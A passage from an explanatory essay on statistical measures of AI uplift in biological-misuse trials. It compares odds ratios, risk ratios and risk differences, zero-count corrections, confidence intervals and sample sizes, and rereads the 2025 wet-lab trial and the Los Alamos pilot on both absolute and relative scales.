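Both odds ratios are correct, but they measure different things. The odds ratio of 9 is for people with the same training, and the 5.4 is for the two groups as a whole, without adjusting for training. This makes odds ratios hard to compare across studies. If one team adjusts for training, programming skill and question difficulty while another adjusts for nothing, the first team would tend to report a larger odds ratio even if AI had the same effect in both studies.

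A low overall success rate does not rule this out. Suppose 2% of participants are highly skilled, and AI raises their success rate from 50% to 90%. For the other 98%, it raises the rate from 0.1% to about 0.9%. The odds ratio is again 9 for both kinds of participant. In the trial as a whole, success rises from 1.1% to 2.7%, which gives a risk ratio of 2.4 and an odds ratio of 2.5. These two are close because success is rare in both groups. But a model that adjusts for skill would give an odds ratio of 9, nearly four times the overall risk ratio. An adjusted odds ratio reliably approximates the risk ratio only if success is rare for every kind of participant, both with and without AI. A trial of supposed novices that accidentally recruits a few very able people would not meet that condition.

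### Getting success rates back from a model

Researchers who have fitted a logistic regression can recover the success rates without giving up its advantages. They use the model to predict the chance of success with AI access for everyone in the trial, from both groups, and average the predictions to get the adjusted p1. They then do the same without AI access to get the adjusted p0. They can calculate a risk difference or a risk ratio from these two rates. To get a confidence interval, they can draw many random samples of the trial's participants, with some people appearing more than once, and repeat the whole procedure for each sample.

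In the example with equal numbers of trained and untrained people, the predictions with AI are 50% for half the participants and 90% for the other half, which average 70%. Without AI, they are 10% and 50%, which average 30%. Averaging the predictions converts the model's odds ratio of 9 back into the 40-point difference observed in the trial.

Making one prediction for an average participant is a common shortcut, but it gives a different result from averaging the predictions for real participants. A person halfway between the trained and the untrained on the log-odds scale would have a 25% chance of success without AI and a 75% chance with it. The shortcut therefore gives a difference of 50 percentage points and a risk ratio of 3, compared with the true values of 40 points and 2.3.

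A similar effect may explain why Zhang's adjusted accuracy with AI was only a little over 17%, when the AI group's mean score was 25% or more on six of the eight benchmarks. The 5% and the 17% may be predictions for a typical novice facing a typical question. Such predictions tend to be lower than the averages when most chances of success are low, because a few easy questions or able people pull the average up. Zhang does not describe the adjustment in enough detail to confirm this, but if so, the average gain across all the questions could be larger than 12 points.

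The researchers in the same study used the better procedure for yes-or-no features of the written responses. They averaged the models' predictions across questions and reported differences in percentage points. For example, AI access made signs of frustration 38.6 points more common. If they had reported the accuracy result in the same form, with both averaged rates, readers would have had no multiple to misread.

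Readers who have only a published odds ratio often use the conversion given earlier, RR = OR / (1 − p0 + p0 × OR), which Jun Zhang and Kai Yu proposed in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1998. It is exact when the odds ratio comes directly from the two groups' success rates. With the overall odds ratio of 5.4 and the baseline of 30%, it gives the correct risk ratio of 2.3. But Zhang and Yu also recommended it for adjusted odds ratios, where it gives wrong answers because it combines an odds ratio for people of the same kind with a baseline for everyone. With the adjusted odds ratio of 9 and the same 30% baseline, it gives a risk ratio of 2.6 and a success rate with AI of 79% instead of the true 70%. In the trial with a few highly skilled participants, it gives a risk ratio of 8.3 instead of 2.4. Confounding can add to the error. Applying the formula to each end of a confidence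 interval also treats p0 as known exactly, so the new interval is usually too narrow.

The success rates calculated above from UK AISI's figure of 4.7 use the same formula. They are exact if that figure comes from a simple comparison of the two groups. If it comes from a model that adjusts for differences between participants, the AI group's true success rate at each baseline would probably be lower than calculated, and so would the risk ratio and the risk difference.

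## Estimating uplift when a group has few successes or none

Converting one measure into another requires a baseline success rate, and a trial with few successes may not provide a usable one. Suppose 50 people attempt a task with the internet alone and none succeeds, while 5 of another 50 succeed with AI. The risk difference is 10 percentage points, but calculating the risk ratio would require dividing by zero. Methods of estimating uplift that nearly agree in large trials give very different answers for this one.

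### What zero successes can rule out

A control group with no successes still limits how high the baseline could be. If a share p of people could do the task unaided, the chance that all 50 would fail is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p reaches 5.8%. Any higher rate would produce zero successes less than 5% of the time, so 5.8% is the upper 95% confidence limit for the baseline.

The **rule of three** is a shortcut for this calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit for a group of n people with no successes is about 3/n. For 50 people, the limit is 6%. Lowering it to 1% requires about 300 people with no successes, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000.

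The rule assumes that participants succeed or fail independently and resemble the people whose success rate matters. If they share tips, 50 people provide less information than the formula implies. The rule is also inaccurate for tiny groups. With five people it gives a limit of 60%, when the correct limit is 45%. The limit is one-sided, and an ordinary two-sided interval extends a little further, to about 7% for 50 people.

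### Adding a small number to each count

Adding the usual correction of 0.5 to all four counts makes the AI group's rate 5.5/51, the control group's rate 0.5/51, and their ratio 11. But the trial data give no reason to choose 0.5 over another number. StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options*, the help page of a statistics program, describes 0.5 as the traditional choice, mentions a recommendation to use smaller constants, and says users can enter their own.

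| Added to each count | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 9.6 points |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9.8 points |
| 0.1 | 51 | 10.0 points |
| 0.01 | 501 | 10.0 points |

With groups of equal size, five aided successes and no control successes, the corrected ratio is 1 + 5/c, where c is the added number, so the analyst can obtain any ratio above 1 by choosing c. The risk difference hardly changes with c. Reporting only "11 times as likely", the result when c is 0.5, hides this problem. A confidence interval partly reveals it, because the standard formula gives a range of 0.6 to 194 when c is 0.5 and 0.1 to about 26,000 when c is 0.1.

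Corrections do worse when the groups differ in size. If nobody succeeds among 50 people with AI or among 100 without it, adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 1.98, an apparent doubling that comes entirely from the difference in group sizes.

### Tests and intervals that need no correction

**Fisher's exact test** avoids the correction by calculating probabilities directly from the random assignment. If AI made no difference, the same five people would have succeeded in either group. The chance that all five were assigned to the AI group is then 50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96, or 0.028. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results favouring the control group, which doubles the figure to 0.056. The conventional threshold of 0.05 lies between the two, so researchers must choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before they see the results. Hong and colleagues registered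 a one-sided test in advance. They later replaced an approximate test with Fisher's because there were so few successes, but did so before learning which participants had AI.

One more control success would raise the one-sided p-value from 0.028 to 0.10. With four or fewer successes in the whole trial, the p-value could not fall to 0.05 even if all of them were in the AI group. The test therefore misses real effects more often than necessary. If 3% of people could do the task with or without AI, the test would wrongly find uplift in only about 0.4% of trials of this size, although the threshold allows 5%. The test also doesn't estimate how large the uplift is.

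Researchers need a confidence interval for that. The Wald interval, the simplest one for a risk difference, estimates each group's uncertainty from its observed success rate, so it treats a group with no successes as having no uncertainty. Here it runs from 1.7 to 18.3 percentage points. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) warn in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* that this interval and its usual counterpart for the risk ratio perform poorly unless the sample is large.

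The Newcombe interval, one of the methods compared in *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022), starts with a Wilson interval for each group. A Wilson interval contains every true rate for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. It runs from 0% to 7.1% for the control group and from 4.3% to 21.4% for the AI group. If l and u are the lower and upper limits for each group, the limits for the difference are:

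- Lower: (p1 − p0) − √[(p1 − l1)² + (u0 − p0)²]
- Upper: (p1 − p0) + √[(u1 − p1)² + (p0 − l0)²]

These give 0.9 and 21.4 percentage points. AI might have enabled anywhere from about one person in a hundred to about one in five. That range is wide, but an assessor can use it.

A **score interval** treats the risk ratio in a similar way. For each candidate ratio, the analyst finds the pair of success rates with that ratio that best fits the data, then measures how far the observed counts are from the expected ones. For a ratio of 1, the best fit is a 5% success rate in both groups. That gives 2.5 expected successes in each, which is too far from the observed 5 and 0 to be plausible. The smallest plausible ratio is 1.36. Ratios of 1,000 and even a million are also plausible, since rates of 0.01% and 10%, for example, give expected counts almost equal to those observed. The interval therefore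 starts at 1.36 and has no upper limit. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) gives the formula for one version, the Koopman interval, which Hong and colleagues used. It has to be solved numerically.

Score intervals rely on an approximation that becomes less accurate when successes are few. In this trial, the score interval excludes a ratio of 1, but the two-sided Fisher test does not rule out chance, so whether one concludes that AI "worked" or "did not work" depends on the method used.

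Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they compare how often an extreme event occurs in simulations with and without greenhouse gas emissions. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2017), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, show that some methods can give an interval even when the event never occurs in the simulations without emissions and the estimated ratio is infinite. They prefer these methods to the bootstrap, a resampling method that researchers also use to get intervals from a logistic regression. Resampling cannot help with a control group of 50 failures, because every new sample also has 50 failures.

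### Penalised and Bayesian estimates

Ordinary logistic regression also fails when no control participant succeeds. Its estimates are the coefficients that make the observed results most probable, and in this case a larger AI coefficient always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. Software may stop at some very large number and report it as an ordinary estimate.

Firth's method multiplies the probability of the data by a penalty that shrinks as the coefficients become extreme, which keeps the best estimate finite. In a simple comparison of two groups, this is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each count, and the invented trial's odds ratio becomes 12.2. Unlike a hand correction, Firth's method also works when the model includes participants' experience or other variables. But it adds information that the trial did not provide. The fitted success rates are 10.8% and 1.0%, which imply nearly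 six successes in 100 people when only five occurred.

Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016), in *Sparse data bias*, object that Firth's penalty can correspond to implausible assumptions and can leave ratios much too large. In their example, 3 of 4 children with leukaemia and 1 of 20 healthy children had fathers with high radiation exposure. The odds ratio is 57, but moving one child with leukaemia from the exposed group to the unexposed group would reduce it to 19. Firth's method gives 30.3. Greenland and colleagues prefer to state openly, before looking at the data, what range of effects is believable; this statement is called a prior. If the true odds ratio were above 40, there would probably have been a massive leukaemia outbreak among exposed families, so they use a prior that gives a 95% chance to values between 1/39 and 39, which lowers the estimate to 11.6.

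Mathematically, this is a Bayesian analysis, which combines a prior with the data. The next table shows the best-fitting rates for the invented trial under three priors of this type.

| 95% prior range for the odds ratio | p0 | p1 | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/648 to 648 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 11.8 | 10.8 | 8.3 points |
| 1/39 to 39 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 points |
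| 1/4 to 4 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 points |

All three estimates come from the same 100 people. The ratio depends mostly on the prior, because the trial provides almost no information about how far below 6% the baseline is. The prior affects the risk difference less, though the narrowest one still cuts it by more than half.

Greenland and colleagues recommend a range so wide that hardly any researcher would object to it, and they distrust ranges based only on expert opinion. A range that is wide enough for epidemiology may be too narrow for AI. If an AI system raised success from 0.1% to 10%, the odds ratio would be 111, and a prior centred on no effect with an upper limit of 39 would pull the estimate down in the case that worries assessors. A better-founded prior could come from earlier control groups that attempted the same task. Bayesian models can also borrow information from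 related tasks with more successes, as Hong and colleagues did with their five tasks, on the assumption that AI has similar effects on all of them.

### What medicine learned from pooling rare events

Combining several small trials is another way to get more successes. Medical reviewers do this to look for rare side effects, but their early methods often gave misleading results. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies that tested the methods on simulated trials with known effects.

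Sweeting and colleagues (2004) found that when the groups differ in size, adding to each group an amount proportional to the reciprocal of the other group's size is preferable to adding a fixed 0.5. In the earlier example of 50 people with AI and 100 without, this means adding about 0.33 to the AI counts and 0.67 to the control counts. The ratio is then 1 instead of 1.98, as it should be when nobody has succeeded.

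Bradburn and colleagues (2007) found that many common methods were biased when events were rare, including the usual ways of applying the 0.5 correction. Pooled risk differences had intervals that were too wide and often failed to detect real effects, so the risk difference is a poor choice for combining many trials, even though it handles a zero best in a single trial. The Peto odds ratio, which requires no correction, performed best at event rates below 1%. It is e^[(O − E)/V], where O is the number of successes in the AI group, E is the number expected if AI had no effect, and V is the variance of O under the same assumption. In the invented trial, O is 5, E is 2.5 and V is 1.2, which gives an odds ratio of 8.0.

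Deeks and colleagues add two conditions, that the groups be of similar size and that the effect not be exceptionally large. The second condition seriously limits the method's use in misuse trials. If success is rare, the groups are equal and every success is in the AI group, (O − E)/V is always close to 2, so the Peto odds ratio is about 7.4 however many successes there are. A trial with 50 successes among 5,000 people with AI and none among 5,000 without it would give 7.5, slightly less than in the invented trial. When effects are large or events less rare, the methods that did best included logistic regression and the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio without corrections. The Mantel-Haenszel method sums the trials' results before dividing, so it can handle a zero in one trial if another trial has a control success.

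When reviewers pool ratios, they usually exclude trials in which nobody has the event, because two rates close to zero could have any ratio. In *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, adding such trials to an analysis of heparin for preventing pulmonary embolism removed a statistically significant benefit. These trials still provide information about absolute rates. If nobody succeeded in either group of 50, a misuse assessor would learn nothing about the ratio but could be fairly confident that fewer than 6% of similar people would succeed with that AI system.

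The dispute over the diabetes drug rosiglitazone showed how much these choices can matter. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with the drug (p = 0.03), and the odds of death from cardiovascular causes 1.64 times as high (p = 0.06). Fewer than 1% of patients had either event. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found 12 more eligible trials in which nobody had either event. When they pooled risk differences across all 54 trials, neither result was significant (p = 0.06 and 0.16). When they kept only comparisons in which the groups differed only in the drug, both results were significant (p = 0.01 and 0.03).

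The result weakened partly because Friedrich and colleagues included the event-free trials and partly because they switched from odds ratios to risk differences, which often miss real effects when events are rare. Nearly all their estimates still pointed towards harm. The choice of method mainly affected whether the p-values fell below 0.05, so a regulator who treated 0.05 as the boundary between safe and dangerous could have reached either verdict.

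### How many participants a trial needs

A larger trial would avoid most of these problems, but the required size depends on which measure the researchers want to detect a change in. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. With a two-sided 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

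*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a slightly longer version of this formula. The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the threshold and the power.

| p0 | People per group to detect a doubling | Expected control successes | People per group to detect a 10-point gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 78 | 16 | 290 |
| 5% | 430 | 22 | 137 |
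| 1% | 2,300 | 23 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 24 | 72 |

Detecting a doubling takes about 20 control successes at any of these baselines, so each tenfold fall in a low baseline requires about ten times as many people. A gain of 10 points becomes easier to detect as the baseline falls, because chance produces few successes in either group. A trial of 85 people per group can therefore reasonably test whether AI enables one novice in ten to succeed at a very hard task, but it can't show whether AI has doubled a 1% success rate. The formula is approximate, and exact tests require somewhat more people when successes are rare.

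Researchers must also guess the baseline in advance, and the guess may be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues sized their trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. At the much lower baseline they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a trial at the smallest practical scale. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and five to use the internet plus ChatGPT o1. Everyone had up to two attempts at the same harmless three-day exercise. A laboratory test then checked the samples from those who finished.

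| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 | 40 points |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Passed the laboratory test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 20 points |

Success was three times as common with AI on the first attempt and a third more common after two attempts, but neither ratio means much because each person accounts for 20 percentage points of their group's success rate. If AI had no effect, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would still occur 26% of the time, and the Newcombe interval for the 40-point difference runs from −16 to 73 points. The pilot's text mentions only one additional control participant finishing on the second attempt, while its totals and its table of individual results imply two. Counting one instead of two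 would change the two-attempt ratio from 1.3 to 2.

Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the control group's results are not a true unaided baseline. The researchers concluded that their task was too easy to reveal uplift and recommend tasks that very few people, or none, can complete without AI. Such tasks make a large absolute gain easier to see, but the ratio is undefined if no one in the control group succeeds. Even if all five control participants had failed, the true baseline could have been as high as 45%.

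Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing and concentrate on how people use AI and where they go wrong. That is sensible advice for a study of ten people. For example, they noticed that an earlier version of the system told volunteers to press red buttons that their equipment didn't have. But a developer can't learn from observations like this whether 1% or 20% of novices would succeed. Their rule of thumb for sample size doesn't help either. It sets the size of the AI group at one divided by the chance that a determined person gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance implies 100 people. A group of 100 would often have no successes even if AI enabled 1% of people to succeed.

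### Easier outcomes and their price

Instead of recruiting thousands of people, researchers can measure a more common outcome. The simplest option is an easier task, but success on it may be weak evidence about the barrier that stops most people. A milestone, a defined point partway through the real task, keeps more of the difficulty, but it has to come early enough for a fair number of people to reach it. Hong and colleagues put their milestones late in each task, which made it harder to distinguish participants who had made real progress from those who had barely started.

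Another option, recommended by the Los Alamos researchers, is to divide the task into segments and let everyone attempt each one, giving those who fail a segment the materials they need for the next. Suppose a task has three segments, and in groups of 50 people, 20% pass each segment without AI and 40% pass each with it. If passing each segment is independent of passing the others, 0.8% would complete the whole task unaided and 6.4% with AI, a ratio of 8. The approximate confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 25. It has a finite upper limit even though a control group of 50 would probably include nobody who could complete the whole task. However, the calculation assumes independence and leaves out the difficulty of combining the segments.

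Researchers can also record the last step each person reached and analyse all the steps together. The usual model, ordinal logistic regression, assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same factor. If AI helps people plan and choose materials but not carry out the final procedure, the model will combine these effects into one estimate and wrongly show a benefit for the final procedure.

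Graded scores give information about every participant, including those who fail. Researchers can estimate a rare success rate by fitting a curve to the scores and calculating the share of it above the passing mark. Paciorek and colleagues describe the equivalent method for extreme weather and caution that it depends on the curve being right far out in the tail. Suppose scores average 50 without AI and 55 with it, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups and a passing mark of 75. A normal curve gives success rates of 0.6% and 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7. A curve with the same averages and spread but heavier tails (a t distribution with five degrees of freedom) gives 1.2% and 2.5%, a ratio of 2.1. In a trial of ordinary size, too few scores fall near the passing mark for researchers to tell which curve is right.

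All these remedies share the weakness that progress may not lead to success. Suppose 40 of 100 people reach a milestone unaided and 80 of 100 reach it with AI. If 5% of those who reach it in either group go on to finish, AI doubles final success, but only from 2% to 4%, so a 40-point gain at the milestone becomes a 2-point gain at the end. The relative gain may also be smaller, because the additional people who reach the milestone with AI may be less skilled than those who would have reached it alone. If only 1% of these additional people finish, final success rises from 2% to 2.4%.

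In the Los Alamos pilot, one person in each group finished every step and then failed the laboratory test. In the 2025 trial, participants with AI got further through the tasks but did not complete the core sequence more often. To find out whether a milestone predicts success equally well with and without AI, researchers would have to compare how often people in each group who reach it go on to finish, which requires more successes than they have.

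## The 2025 wet-lab trial read on both scales

Only nine people in the 2025 trial completed all three core tasks, 4 of the 77 with AI and 5 of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 45. Even so few successes can rule out some large effects of AI, but which ones depends on whether you take the difference between the two success rates or their ratio.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had no written procedures and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before random assignment. The models came without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the classifiers can't explain the AI group's low success rate. In other ways the trial was easier than reality. Participants didn't have to obtain equipment or set up a laboratory, and they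 attempted the tasks separately rather than as one workflow. Passing all three tasks therefore didn't show that someone could complete a real project from start to finish.

### What the main result rules out

Hong and colleagues registered the difference between the two success rates as their primary estimand, the quantity a trial sets out to estimate, before they knew who had access to AI. Their abstract gives both success rates for the main outcome, but its only effect size is a ratio, and their main figure plots only ratios. The differences appear only in an appendix table.

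The middle column below gives the actual result. The last column shows what the same methods would give if only one control participant had succeeded. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | 5 control successes (actual) | 1 control success (invented) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success with AI | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Risk difference | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 3.9 points (−2.7 to 11.4) |
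| Risk ratio | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 3.9 (0.61 to 26) |
| One-sided Fisher p-value | 0.76 | 0.19 |

On the absolute scale, AI access might have reduced the number of successes per 100 people by up to 10 or increased it by up to 7. The trial therefore gives good evidence against a gain of 10 percentage points or more. On the relative scale, it gives good evidence against a tripling of the success rate but is compatible with a doubling.

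The largest plausible absolute gain is 6.9 percentage points, the upper limit of the interval for the difference. Multiplying the observed baseline of 6.6% by the highest plausible ratio, 2.62, would give 17.2%, a gain of 10.7 points, which is too high. The two intervals are consistent, because a ratio as high as 2.62 is plausible only if the true baseline was lower than 6.6%. Of the pairs of rates with that ratio, 3.2% and 8.4% fit the data best, and they differ by 5.2 points.

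With four fewer control successes, the headline result would have changed from success being a fifth less likely with AI to almost four times as likely, and the upper limit of the ratio would have risen tenfold. The difference would have moved by about five percentage points, and its upper limit would have risen from 6.9 to 11.4. The result would not have been statistically significant in either case. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, warns in its plain-language summary that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

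### What planners and forecasters expected

While the trial was running, its organisers asked outside subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to predict the result. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes this companion survey.

| | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
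|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 15.0 points | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Both expected gains are far above 6.9 points, the upper limit of the interval for the difference, but both expected ratios are below 2.62, the upper limit of the interval for the ratio. A prediction that AI would get 15 more novices in every 100 through the core tasks was therefore almost certainly wrong for these models in these conditions, though AI may still have roughly doubled the success rate.

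The forecast was much further off for the AI group than for the control group. A Wilson interval for the control group runs from 2.8% to 14.5%, which includes the forecast of 12%. The interval for the AI group runs from 2.0% to 12.6%, and even its upper end is less than half the forecast of 27%. This comparison doesn't require an effect measure, and it may be the trial's most useful result for an assessor who wants to know how many novices could succeed with the AI of mid-2025.

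Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered because so few people succeeded, which is right for relative effects. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. By the approximate formula given earlier, which assumes a two-sided test, a trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

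The trial was big enough to detect large absolute gains. Detecting a rise of 15 points from the same baseline takes only about 80 people per group, roughly the number the trial had. If AI had added the planned 21.6 points to the lower baseline, the researchers would have had at least the planned chance of detecting it. The low baseline therefore weakened the trial as a test of whether AI doubles success, but not of whether AI enables a large share of novices to succeed.

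Each group had only four or five successes, too few for the original z-test, which relies on a normal curve, so Fisher's exact test replaced it. The switch made no practical difference, because the z-test would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.64 instead of 0.76. Both values are high because the tests checked only for a benefit and the AI group did slightly worse; neither is the probability that AI has no effect. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, a success rate 2.6 times as high as the control group's and 10 percentage points above it.

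### The separate tasks

More people passed the individual tasks, and there the two scales disagree about where AI helped most.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Micropipetting | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 4.2 points (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
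| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 (18%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 of 76 (12%) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 5 of 76 (7%) | 8 of 77 (10%) | 3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Cell culture has by far the largest gain, 13.6 points, with 11 more people passing with AI than without, but it ranks third by ratio. The trial's main figure plots ratios, so RNA quantification, which has the largest, looks like the task where AI helped most. Its gain ranks fourth, with only three more people passing with AI than without. The odds ratio, like the difference, is higher for cell culture (1.79) than for RNA quantification (1.65).

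The ranking by ratio is also fragile. If two more control participants had passed RNA quantification, its ratio would have fallen from 1.58 to 1.13, below cell culture's 1.25. Two more control successes in cell culture would have lowered its ratio only to 1.19.

Cell culture is the only task with much evidence of an effect, and even there the one-sided p-value was 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the control group passed (p = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out means the groups are no longer fully randomized. Hong and colleagues also tested four separate tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and four independent tests of a useless tool would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. Better evidence for the effect is that the AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner (p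 = 0.02), although this comes from the same people doing the same task.

The virus production result partly reflects the cell culture result, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If everyone who passed virus production had met that condition, 14 of 53 eligible people (26%) passed with AI and 9 of 42 (21%) without it. The ratio falls from 1.54 to 1.23, so about half of the apparent effect on virus production, on a logarithmic scale, would come from AI helping more people qualify. The comparison among eligible people is no longer randomized, since AI may have helped weaker participants qualify.

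The baseline success rate also depended partly on where the researchers set the pass mark. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the small quantities of material they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. They used their own staff's results to guide the new mark. A stricter mark would probably have left fewer successes in both groups and made the ratio even less stable.

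### The pooled estimate and the "2.6-fold" limit

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues decided to fit a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. The model is a logistic regression that gives each participant a skill level and each task its own AI effect, but assumes that the five effects come from a common distribution. This assumption pulls an estimate based on few successes towards the average of the other tasks.

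For the three core tasks together, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the model and its priors are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this interval. The raw ratio was 0.79, an apparent loss. The modelled ratio shows a probable gain because it also uses evidence from people who passed some tasks but not all three. Using that evidence is reasonable if AI affects the tasks in similar ways, but an assessor who doubts this has no direct evidence of a benefit on the main outcome.

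The better-known figure, an "approximate 1.4-fold increase", is the model's prediction for new participants attempting a new task of the same general kind. The estimate is 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The upper limit of 2.62 is, by coincidence, the same as that of the confidence interval for the raw ratio on the main outcome, but the raw ratio is for completing three particular tasks, while the model's estimate is for a single typical task.

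Hong and colleagues conclude that uplift on a typical task is probably modest, "with a 95% credible upper bound excluding effects over 2.6X". Whether a 2.6-fold effect is modest depends on the baseline. The table applies the same ratio at every baseline, though the true ratio may differ between them.

| p0 | p1 at a ratio of 1.42 | p1 at a ratio of 2.62 | Risk difference at 2.62 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
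| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.26% | 0.16 points |
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 1.6 points |
| 6.6% | 9.3% | 17.2% | 10.7 points |
| 18.8% | 26.7% | 49.3% | 30.5 points |
| 38% | 54% | 99.6% | 61.6 points |

If the baseline had been the 18.8% that the researchers expected, the same limit would have allowed for AI helping almost a third of all novices complete a task they would otherwise have failed, an effect few people would call modest. At a baseline of 0.1%, the limit would allow only one or two additional successes per 1,000 people.

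The limit also depends on which tasks went into the model. More than half of the control group passed cell culture, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with AI had passed. The highest possible ratio for micropipetting was 1.29, so neither task could have shown a 2.6-fold effect. Because the model works with odds, an AI effect of a given size produces a ratio near 1 on an easy task and a larger one on a hard task. A limit that covers both kinds may be too low for the hard tasks that matter most in a misuse assessment. The separate intervals for virus production and RNA quantification extend to 3.3 and 4.4.

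### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. These results amount to far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence for uplift, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. If a few more people in the AI group start a task, that group's share can rise at every later step.

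The researchers therefore fitted an ordinal logistic regression to the last step each person reached, separately for each task. The model gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the odds ratio for getting further with AI is above 1, but the evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. They describe the odds ratio as how much "more likely" someone with AI was to reach a more advanced step, which repeats the mistake of reading an odds ratio as a multiple of the success rate.

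The absolute and relative measures again rank AI's benefit differently. The ratio is higher for the RNA quantification milestone than for cell culture (1.97 against 1.17), but the absolute gain is slightly larger for cell culture (10.9 percentage points against 9.0). The AI group's lead on early steps may mean that AI mostly helped people get started. For example, participants with AI submitted their first requests for cloning materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

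### How people interpreted the result

Active Site's summary puts the uplift for an average novice between 0.69 and 2.4 times. This range matches the pooled model's interval for the core tasks, but readers could easily take it for the uncertainty in the raw result because it comes straight after the two success rates of 5% and 7%. The interval from the raw counts is much wider, from 0.24 to 2.62.

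In his post for METR, Righetti writes that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's predictions. Lowering an estimate is easier to justify for someone who had expected a large absolute gain than for someone whose estimate rested on AI doubling a small chance of success.

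Righetti also values the trial for establishing how well novices do unaided, which had been a major point of disagreement. In that context, he gives the example of a future uplift of 15 percentage points. From the trial's baseline, that would be a rise from 6.6% to 21.6%, or 3.3 times as many successes. This is more than twice the largest gain consistent with the 2025 data, so a repeat of the trial that found it would show a real change. It is also the gain that forecasters had expected from the 2025 models. However, the trial established the baseline only roughly, since the control group's interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5%. A 15-point gain would multiply the success rate by about six if the baseline were 2.8%, but only by about two if it were 14.5%.

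Righetti points out that a trial like this measures the model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it. The result is therefore not an upper limit on how much AI can help a novice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs of an experiment might have helped the models find faults. Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so heavier use alone might not have changed much. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

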